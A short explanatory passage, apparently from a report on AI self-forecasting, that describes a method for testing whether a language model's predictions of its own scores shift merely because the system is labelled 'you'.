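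Forecasts don't necessarily show the same bias. For example, in the study of machine-learning experiments, models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other predictors were. A tester can check for a label effect by asking a predictor to forecast its own score on the same items twice, once with the system labeled "you" and once with it labeled "another language model", and then doing the same for a different system. If "you" raises the forecasts equally for both systems, the change comes from the label and not from knowledge of either system.
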